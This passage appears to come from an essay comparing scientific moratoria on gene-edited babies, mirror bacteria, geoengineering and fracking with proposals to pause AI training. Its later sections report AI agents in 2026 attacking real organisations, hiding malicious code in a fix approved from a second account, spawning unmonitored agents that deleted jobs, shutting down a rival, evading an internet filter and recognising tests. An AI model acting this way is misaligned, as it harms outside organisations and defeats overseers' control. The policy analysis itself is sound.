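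Critics of the 2017 report argue that it replaced a prohibition with a set of conditions, and that an ambitious scientist will always judge that he has met them. The timing partly supports this argument. According to the investigators, He Jiankui began recruiting couples in March 2017, a month after the academies published the report. But he had assembled his team in June 2016, and Chinese rules already prohibited implanting edited embryos. Since he evaded his own country's prohibition, he would probably have ignored one from an American committee too.

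The report probably did more to weaken the restraint of the people around him. Several American scientists knew something of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none raised a public alarm. Colleagues can recognize a breach of a flat prohibition at once, but criteria such as "no reasonable alternative" let them suppose that somebody else is checking. The committee could have kept its conditional finding and removed this ambiguity by adding that no country yet met the conditions and that nobody should proceed until a named authority had certified that the conditions were met.

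Eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium in March 2019. They included Berg and two pioneers of the editing technique, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. The group suggested that the moratorium last about five years, after which each country could decide for itself under the conditions described earlier, including broad agreement at home. Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter with Berg and chaired the 2018 summit in Hong Kong, opposed a formal moratorium because he thought it too rigid for a fast-moving science. Governments did not adopt the proposal.

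In May 2025 two professional societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry alliance called for a ten-year international moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. Start-ups had begun to show interest in the idea, and the three organisations argued that current techniques could not make the edits safely. Nobody can tell whether ten years is enough, so a government would still need a way to judge the evidence in 2035.

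### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things almost always build proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who warned about the risks in December 2024 thought it would take at least a decade.

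Those 38 scientists published an article in *Science* and a technical report of about 300 pages. They reasoned that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might fail to detect or destroy mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them. Mirror bacteria would struggle to digest much of the food in nature, but they could use nutrients that have no handedness, and engineers could equip them to use others. In the worst case, they would spread widely and cause fatal infections in many species.

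The group also found safeguards inadequate. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but it might evolve out of the dependence, or someone malicious might remove it. The scientists therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not support attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Reviewers of fracking, by contrast, thought that regulation could limit the harm.

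Several of the scientists who argued against creating mirror cells had been interested in making them. By the reasoning in the worked example, the case for stopping is also strong, because the possible loss is enormous and irreversible, while a halt would sacrifice little. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules, some of which may become useful drugs, without a living mirror cell. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025.

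Critics question where the line would fall. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism remains very remote and that fear of it should not hold back work on mirror molecules. Both sides want to allow simple mirror molecules and oppose releasing a mirror bacterium, but they disagree about the steps in between, such as building a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build proteins, and a mirror version could produce drugs more cheaply but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. It is also difficult to set a condition for ending the pause. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but the most direct evidence would come from a mirror organism, which they have agreed not to make.

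### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. The European Commission asked its Group of Chief Scientific Advisors to assess the idea. In December 2024, the group recommended an EU-wide moratorium on using it to offset warming, and an international agreement that would rule out deployment for the foreseeable future.

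Cooling the planet in this way would leave carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would continue to acidify. It could also change rainfall, helping some regions and harming others. If a war or a political crisis interrupted the spraying, temperatures could rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without it. Engineering standards for the aircraft or the particles would not address this danger, because preventing it would require one or more governments to keep spraying for decades.

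The advisers wanted responsible research into both the benefits and the dangers to continue, with a review of the evidence every five to ten years. Opponents of geoengineering object that research makes deployment more likely by creating experts and companies with a stake in it. Supporters worry that the word "moratorium" will deter funders, and that a government facing a climate emergency would then act in ignorance. The advisers' distinction between research and use is sensible as long as experiments are small, but it becomes harder to apply as they grow, because a test large enough to measure a change in the climate would itself be a deployment.

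### Can scientists judge their own field?

Critics argued from the start that scientists who assess their own work define its risks too narrowly. During the Asilomar conference, the campaign group Science for the People circulated a letter calling for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part, but the participants never formally discussed it. The group pointed out in *Dealing With Experts* that publications, appointments and reputations depended on exploiting discoveries quickly. A witness quoted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) wanted people from other fields on review committees, because it is "much too easy to argue that one's own work is the most important kind".

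Self-interest does not always favour going ahead. The scientists who wrote the mirror bacteria report gave up a line of research, and Berg postponed his own experiment before most people had heard of the problem. Outsiders could hardly have spotted these dangers first. Self-interest can even encourage restraint. The organisations that called for a ten-year moratorium on edited babies represent people who treat existing patients with gene therapy, and another scandal could damage their field too.

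The criticism is more convincing about the choice of questions. Asilomar's organisers confined the meeting to accidental biological hazards, leaving out deliberate weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Even on that subject, the experts' knowledge had gaps. When Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked members of the working group on bacteria which of them had handled microbes that cause epidemics, they admitted that they probably had too little experience. Berg and colleagues also acknowledged that molecular biologists would need help from people who study how bacteria live outside the laboratory.

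Hiring an independent assessor removes only part of the conflict of interest. Gryphon Scientific did not run the disputed virus experiments, but NIH commissioned its study, funded the research under review and announced the end of the pause. In Cambridge, the universities supplied much of the testimony. Residents with no stake in the experiments decided which questions to pursue, and elected councillors decided when work could resume.

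## Do expert findings change whether the public accepts a moratorium?

The British public turned against fracking while the government was still saying that experts considered the risks manageable. Experiments suggest that giving people more technical information does little to change their views on relaxing the rules or lifting the moratorium. The effect of an expert's conclusion by itself is less clear, because few of these studies varied it.

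### The British tracker

In December 2013 the British government began regularly asking people whether, from what they knew or had heard, they supported or opposed extracting shale gas "to generate the UK's heat and electricity". At first 27% supported it and 21% opposed it. Carbon Brief's *Shale gas remains UK's most divisive energy source, poll shows* reports that opponents led by 27% to 26% in one September survey, and supporters by 24% to 23% in a later one. Each survey covered only about 2,000 people, giving a margin of error of roughly two points either way, so these one-point leads mean little.

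From March 2015, opponents of fracking consistently outnumbered supporters. In September 2019, BEIS (2019), the department then responsible for energy, found a record 44% against it and 11% in favour among 4,201 adults interviewed at home. Another 43% neither supported nor opposed it, mostly because they did not know enough about it.

A survey that offers no neutral answer makes both camps look larger. One such survey, *UK National Survey of Public Attitudes Towards Shale Gas, 2019* (Evensen, Devine-Wright and Whitmarsh, 2019), found 56% against, 32% in favour and 12% who did not know. *Support for fracking is at an all-time low, says new survey* (Anscombe, 2016) reports that support in a separate University of Nottingham series fell from over 58% in July 2013 to just over 37% in October 2016. The levels differ widely between surveys, but opponents led in all of them by the end.

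The government's tracker showed an apparent recovery in support for fracking in 2020, to just under a quarter. Drill or Drop's *Fracking opposition remains ahead of support* (2020) warns that the new figures cannot be compared with the old ones, because the pandemic had forced the department to replace home interviews with an online panel.

In 2016 the Cabinet Office interviewed 28 representatives of industry and government about the slow progress of shale gas. Drill or Drop's *Public opposition root cause of slow progress of UK fracking* (2019) quotes the confidential report, which concluded that they agreed "the root cause for this is the current low public acceptance of shale". Unearthed's *Government finally releases secret fracking report* (2019) complains that officials treated low acceptance as a communications problem, to be solved with a "pro-shale national/regional narrative" and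 "shale champions".

The Cabinet Office's finding is evidence of what insiders believed. These interviewees also blamed slow planning decisions. The National Audit Office's *Fracking for shale gas in England* (2019) says only that the government attributed the delay "in part" to low acceptance.

The tracker can't show how the academies' 2012 review affected public opinion. The department first asked about support 18 months after the academies reported, so the tracker has no earlier answers to compare. It also has no comparison group of similar people who never heard of the review. Support fell in the following years amid protests and planning disputes, but it might have fallen more steeply without the academies' reassurance.

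The effect of the tremors is a little easier to see. Opposition rose from 35% in June 2019 to 44% in September, and the magnitude 2.9 tremor struck between the two surveys. Drill or Drop's *Lancashire tremors push fracking opposition to record high* (2019) reports that the share of opponents who mentioned earthquakes rose from 36% to 48%. The interviews ended more than a month before the government announced the moratorium, so neither the announcement nor the regulator's report published with it can explain the rise.

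### What happens when people get more information?

Evensen, Varley and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of linguistic framing and information provision on attitudes towards induced seismicity*, surveyed 2,777 British adults in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020. In 2019 the researchers told all respondents that about 60 tremors had occurred at a fracking site, that people had felt only two and that none had caused damage. They also told them that some scientists thought the limit on tremors could safely rise from magnitude 0.5 to 1.5.

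The researchers then randomly split the sample into four groups. One group read nothing more. Another read that a magnitude 1.5 tremor feels like a lorry passing 200 feet from a house with a concrete floor. A third read that such a tremor is 316 times smaller than one that would damage buildings, and the last read both comparisons.

The 2020 survey tested two further messages suggested by geoscientists and people in the oil and gas industry, who were convinced that the public would change its mind if it "only knew" the facts. One described the much higher limits in other countries, and the other compared the tremors with shaking from mining and quarrying.

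| Question | Extra information | Average answer (1 = strongly oppose, 6 = strongly support) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit to 1.5? (2019) | None | 2.59 |
| | Lorry comparison | 2.68 |
| | Numerical comparison | 2.69 |
| | Both comparisons | 2.83 |
| Lift the moratorium? (2020) | None | 2.96 |
| | Limits in other countries | 3.06 |
| | Shaking from other industries | 3.08 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Every average rose slightly, so the messages may have had a small effect that the survey could not detect. But even the largest difference, 0.24 points, left the average well below 3.5, the midpoint between opposing and supporting the change. The averages also leave out people who answered "don't know", who made up 31% of the sample in 2019. These people had often heard nothing about the tremors, and they might be easier to persuade.

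The experiment shows only that the facts behind the scientists' conclusion did little to change the views of people who already knew that conclusion. It cannot show the effect of the scientists' letter, because everyone in 2019 had read about it.

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed 1,500 American adults profiles of fictional scientists with excellent credentials, such as a post at a leading university. Each scientist had written about climate change, nuclear waste disposal or carrying concealed handguns, and the researchers randomly varied whether he described the risk as high or low. They then asked participants whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

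In one study, when a scientist described climate change as a serious danger, 88% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. The second group was much more likely to accept the same scientist when he played down the danger. A favourable review by an expert panel may therefore fail to reassure opponents, because they conclude from its findings that the panel's members are not real experts. However, the study measured reactions to only one scientist and did not ask about moratoria.

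A review that is honest about uncertainty may also be less reassuring. Knoblauch, Stauffacher and Trutnevyte (2018), in *Communicating Low-Probability High-Consequence Risk, Uncertainty and Expert Confidence*, showed 590 people written descriptions of the earthquake risk from geothermal energy or shale gas. People responded well to numbers. But when the text disclosed uncertainty and experts' limited confidence, they found it less clear and became more concerned, so Knoblauch and colleagues saw a trade-off between transparency and reassurance. Reviewers who state their doubts and conditions should expect to reassure people less, but that doesn't justify leaving them out, because the people who became more concerned had learned something true.

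### Is public opposition misinformed?

Defenders of a favourable review often argue that the public has misunderstood the risks, and there is some evidence for this. In surveys by Evensen and colleagues, 59% of respondents in 2019 and 68% in 2020 thought it at least somewhat likely that tremors from fracking would cause damage at the surface. The researchers considered structural damage very unlikely. People who expected damage were more opposed to a higher limit on tremors.

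This belief was a fairly weak predictor of support for a higher limit, though. Its association with support was −0.08 in 2019 and −0.12 in 2020, on a standardised scale where zero means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The strongest predictor, at −0.31 and −0.49, was how negatively people would feel about a local tremor from fracking that they could feel but that caused no damage. Wanting the public to have a voice in decisions about wells also predicted opposition more strongly than expecting damage did. These are correlations, and some people may believe in the damage because they already dislike fracking, in which case correcting the belief might change very little.

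In 2021 the researchers asked how negative people would feel about the same harmless tremor if it had different causes. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average was 7.55 for shale gas, 7.05 for quarry blasting, 6.80 for geothermal energy and 5.08 for natural earth movements. Even when the tremor is the same, residents can reasonably tolerate more disturbance from an industry that they trust or think benefits them. Only 12% of the 2019 sample trusted the shale gas industry a fair amount or a great deal.

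People who said they knew more about fracking were more likely to oppose it. BEIS found that 59% of those who said they knew a lot or a little about it were opposed, compared with 20% of those who said they knew less. This doesn't prove that knowledge creates opposition, because people who dislike fracking have more reason to read about it, and respondents were judging their own knowledge.

Another view is that opponents object to fracking for reasons the academies' review did not cover. The reasons they gave in September 2019 partly support this. The most common was harm to the natural environment, at 57%, while 18% mentioned climate change and 16% wanted the country to develop renewable energy instead. The review did not cover climate or the choice of energy source, but it did cover earthquakes, which 48% of opponents mentioned, and water contamination, which 22% mentioned. Only 8% said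 that fracking would not be regulated effectively, so few raised the objection that follows most directly from the academies' conditional finding.

Each view therefore describes part of the opposition. The misinformation view is the worse guide to policy, because it implies that better information would change people's minds, and Evensen and colleagues found hardly any evidence of that.

People can support a moratorium without believing the official reason for it. Devine-Wright, Ryder and colleagues surveyed 1,674 British adults five weeks after the 2019 fracking moratorium was announced and found strong support for it, as they report in *Induced seismicity or political ploy?*. Asked why the government had imposed it, 42% chose the tremors and 39% the scientific evidence about them, but 29% chose political reasons. Twitter users were more cynical. In the researchers' sample, 96 tweets attributed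 the moratorium to the coming election and only 19 to seismic activity. People who post about fracking aren't typical of the public, but even among them the common complaint was that the halt might be temporary.

### Relevant, credible and legitimate

Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, argue that an assessment influences policy only if the people involved see it as relevant to their decisions, scientifically credible and legitimate. By "legitimate" they mean that its producers were unbiased and treated different values and interests fairly. They also warn that improving one of these qualities can damage another. For example, adding campaigners and company directors to a panel might make it look fairer but less expert.

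The theory fits the evidence on funding. India's environment minister discounted favourable tests of Bt brinjal partly because the company had run so many of them. Research on gas development reviewed by Evensen and colleagues found that the public's belief in the integrity of those responsible mattered even more than belief in their competence. A panel of distinguished engineers may therefore gain little trust by adding another if people suspect its funders.

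The best supporting case on *membership* is the Cambridge citizens' board, whose recommendations satisfied scientists on both sides. An American experiment by McComas and colleagues also offers support, since people found an expert-led process for handling induced tremors less acceptable than one that gave the public a role in deciding whether to use the technology.

The evidence on terms of reference gives the theory less support. Good terms of reference make an assessment more useful, but they can't make people want the technology. The Northern Territory's inquiry asked broad questions but did not win over most participants, and a report closely relevant to its decision did not persuade Maryland's legislature to allow drilling.

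Explaining public acceptance by a review's perceived legitimacy can also be circular. If the only evidence that people considered a review legitimate is that they accepted its findings, legitimacy cannot explain why they accepted them. A fair test would measure what people think of a panel before they learn its findings.

### Polls on an AI pause

Most expert panels on fracking were reassuring, but much of the public was unconvinced. With AI, many of the best-known warnings have come from researchers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that about 60% of the public supported it.

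Another commonly cited figure is harder to interpret. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that 59% of 2,407 paid American respondents supported "the Pause letters", a name it uses for both the call for a pause and a Center for AI Safety statement that did not mention one. The statement reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Someone could agree with that and still prefer stricter testing to a pause.

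Different groups can respond very differently even to an identically worded statement. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center's statement, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

More recent surveys have asked about stronger measures. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured agreement with statements such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". Neither statement describes a moratorium, because the first would only slow development and the second gives no end to the ban. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven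 safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines supporters of a conditional halt with supporters of a permanent ban.

These percentages don't show whether expert warnings caused the support. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) came closer to testing this in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. However, people can worry about AI without supporting a pause. There is therefore much less evidence on whether expert warnings or reassurances change support for an AI pause than there is polling on how many people support one.

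The results for fracking may not apply to AI. By 2019 many British people had held opinions about fracking for years, whereas opinions about AI may still be easier to change. Kahan's experiment suggests that opinions about AI could become harder to change if they became a mark of political identity, because people would then judge experts by whether those experts favoured a pause.

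## What do current AI risk assessments say about pausing training?

Hardly anyone has asked the specialists who assess frontier AI whether companies should stop training it. Governments ask them to summarise the research, and companies ask them whether particular models are safe enough to use. Supporters and opponents of a pause both cite the resulting assessments, much as both sides did in the debate over fracking.

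### Reviews for governments

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest equivalent to the British academies' review of fracking. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The report does not recommend policies, so it neither proposes nor rejects a pause. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may choose measures that don't work, while one that waits for better evidence may act too late.

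Some of their findings still matter for a pause. The 2026 edition reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes a good test result less reassuring. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article on an earlier update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained that recent improvements had come largely without larger training runs. A pause that covered only the largest runs could therefore miss much of the progress. They published that update because the first edition was out of date within nine months, having aged much faster than the academies' account of Lancashire's geology.

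In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and asked it for annual reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Under this mandate, the panel can describe the dangers of further training but cannot recommend a halt. Scottish ministers had set similar terms for their fracking panel.

In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% wanted slower progress, 38% wanted faster progress and 27% preferred the current speed. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. Many researchers evidently thought the risk was serious but did not conclude that slowing down would help. However, the question did not mention a complete halt, and the answers predate the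 events of 2026.

### Tests by outside evaluators

METR, a non-profit organisation, measures what the newest AI models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that its staff have found this increasingly difficult. One common problem is saturation, where a model solves almost every task in a test, so the test can't show how much better the next model is.

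METR has also studied how much AI speeds up AI development. For about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026, its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed employees. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in computing power.

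Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure came from informal polls and interviews, and finishing one task faster does not speed up every other part of a project. The benchmark estimate is the better guide to how quickly the models are improving. If it is right, developers have about half as much time to prepare safeguards for any given level of capability as they would have had otherwise.

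The British government's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous behaviour. In July 2026 it gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with access to the live internet and some of their safeguards removed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, models acted against real targets on their own initiative in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, a model tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine fix to an open-source program and used a second account to approve the change.

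These tests show what models will sometimes do under particular conditions, but they don't measure how often that behaviour would cause serious harm in ordinary use. Anthropic tries to estimate this in its own reports.

### What did Anthropic rate as "low"?

Anthropic publishes a risk report every few months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-written safety rules. The reports rate the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February 2026 and raised the rating to "low" on 14 August. The August rating mainly concerned Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

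Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the rating from eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can conceal.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would cause little harm on average.
3. It is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour without anyone having noticed.
4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations would cause little harm on average.
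5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the known kind or the kind limited to certain situations.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the hidden kind that affects all behaviour.
7. Anthropic has considered the important ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

The third claim is especially important because Anthropic is least confident that safeguards would work if that claim were wrong. It supports the claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the new models, and tests of how they behave. Each kind alone suggests only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic combines them to conclude that it is "very unlikely".

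Combining evidence in this way is legitimate if the pieces are largely independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of hidden misalignment starts at one in five, and that three pieces of evidence are each four times as likely to appear if the model is sound. If the pieces are independent, the odds of misalignment fall from 1:4 to 1:256, a chance of about 0.4%. But if models recognise tests and behave well in them, and all three pieces rely on such tests, together they may be no stronger than one piece, which leaves a chance of about 6%. Anthropic's assessment lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

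The fifth and sixth claims depend on several safeguards. Anthropic protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), isolates models during training and tests, reviews code changes, blocks some dangerous actions and monitors internal use. These safeguards were not all fully in place. According to ai.rud.is, one employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers holding very sensitive material, and the agent created other agents that nobody was monitoring. One of these deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared, and it had no monitoring record to confirm that the deletion was a mistake. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee.

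### Why the rating rose, and who checked it

The British tests were the main reason for the higher rating, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating, and it had not yet reviewed the test records when it published. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, a Japanese news report, also points to Anthropic's own experiments. In one, several agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

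Anthropic's decision to raise the rating was reasonable. If a model attacks strangers in a test, an argument that the risk is very low may be missing something. But the decision also shows that the rating is partly a judgement about how cautious to be, and another company with the same evidence could have kept the lower rating.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review of this part of the report as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic also had Claude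 review the assessment. A model may well spot errors in reasoning, but it is hardly an independent judge of whether models like itself are trustworthy.

METR has been more critical of the reports' sections on the danger that AI will automate research and so advance faster than anyone can manage. Anthropic rated this risk as very low in February, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the rating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets this threshold itself and had revised it since its previous report.

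### One finding, two uses

Someone who wants training to continue can fairly cite the August report. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, thought its formal argument justified an even lower rating, and had outside reviewers look at the work. The attacks that changed the rating happened in a test without the usual safeguards. On this view, a pause would delay the benefits of AI to avoid a danger that is already small.

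People who want to slow AI development can cite the same report. Its risk rating worsened within six months, the rating relies on safeguards with known gaps, and models may be crossing warning thresholds without the company noticing. On this view, the risk is low but rising, and the company should strengthen its safeguards before it builds the next model.

The second reading better fits a decision about training. The August report concerns models that Anthropic had already built, whereas a pause in training would affect their successors. Anthropic warns that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. By the time METR published its review of the research section on 5 November, the company had finished training two newer models, Model 3 and Model 4. The report is therefore fairly good evidence about whether people could keep using Mythos 5, but weak evidence about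 whether it was safe to train a more powerful model.

A rating of "low" is also too imprecise to show whether a pause would do more good than harm. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of a million units, and a pause would prevent it at a loss of 100. The pause is worthwhile if "low" means a chance of one in 1,000, because it avoids an expected loss of 1,000, but not if "low" means one in 100,000, because the expected loss avoided is then only 10. Two people could therefore accept Anthropic's rating but disagree about the pause because they attach different probabilities to the rating.

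### Could a safety case decide whether training continues?

In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British offshore operators have had to prepare them since an inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform explosion, which killed 167 people.

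Such a rule would require the developer to show that its safeguards work before relying on them. Anthropic's risk report already resembles a safety case in the way it links claims to evidence. But the report covers finished models, and as Mowshowitz notes, the current version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't provide enough assurance about the risks.

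Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in a 2024 paper on safety cases for AI, describe several arguments a developer could make for a model's safety. It might argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. Before training starts, nobody can test the finished model for trustworthiness, so the developer would have to rely on predictions from smaller models and on precautions that work however the new model behaves, such as isolating its computers from the internet. During training, evaluators can test partly trained versions.

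For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot escape from its test environment. If the half-trained model then escapes in three of 100 attempts, the argument has failed. Training would stop until the developer had built a stronger environment and shown that the model could not escape from it. This condition for resuming is much clearer than the "compelling new evidence" that British ministers required before fracking could resume.

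A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had prepared a safety case, and an outside adviser had accepted it. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the people involved had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe. AI developers have no such record to reassure them, but they have a strong commercial reason to expect a finding that training can continue. A required safety case would therefore be of little use without a critical reader who has the power to reject it.

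### Incidents that stopped training at OpenAI

Accidents have interrupted training more visibly than risk ratings have. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

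OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

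On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The tests worked as intended this time, since OpenAI found the problem before releasing the model.

Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU also reports cases at Meta and Google. A Meta model attacked another company after a testing firm accidentally left it with internet access, and Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May.

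Many of these accidents happened while companies were testing or training models, so an assessment that a developer completes just before release would have come too late to prevent them. This is a good argument for checking safeguards before training begins, but it also complicates a pause, because tests are the main way to find out whether a model is safe. OpenAI's September pause had to cover some tests because they were dangerous themselves, and the company had to learn how to contain its models before it could safely learn much else about them.

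### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, so it delayed the start "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

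| Halt in 2026 | Stated or reported reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Some reinforcement learning at OpenAI, August | Followed the Hugging Face breach | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Much of the work with OpenAI's most capable models, September | Agents had evaded limits on their internet access or probed government sites | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
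| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Open-ended |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, November | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks |

Anthropic used the time to make safety and security changes. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, had set up highly restricted computers for its most sensitive models, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Scripps News adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

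Amodei opposes a wider halt. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He also wrote that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). This safety finding is conditional, and Amodei treated it that way when he delayed his own company's training because the safeguards for the next model were not ready. Mowshowitz replies that even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate" for the systems it hopes to build. If he is right, no company can yet meet the condition, and a six-week delay is too short to change that.

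Critics have also asked whether the delay was real. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company would have used its computers for something else at that point in its normal cycle anyway. Anthropic did have a reason to be truthful, because it mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, and false statements to investors carry legal penalties. Anthropic therefore probably moved a date, as techtrenches.dev accepts, but the filing does not show how much safety work the company would have done without the delay.

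The statement that no incident prompted the delay is equally hard to check. It may well be true of the immediate decision, although Anthropic set its higher standard after months of accidents at several companies, including Anthropic. Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January, but Anthropic will decide what counts as satisfactory, so outsiders can't easily judge that condition either.

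### Can embedded evaluators check the companies?

The companies therefore write the risk ratings, choose the thresholds and decide when their own pauses end. Their findings may still be accurate. Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures and raised its own risk rating even though it thought its arguments did not require it. But developers profit from training, and outsiders usually lack the information to tell whether an assessment is careful or just suits the developer. The British academies had recommended that someone independent of a well's operator check its design, for much the same reason.

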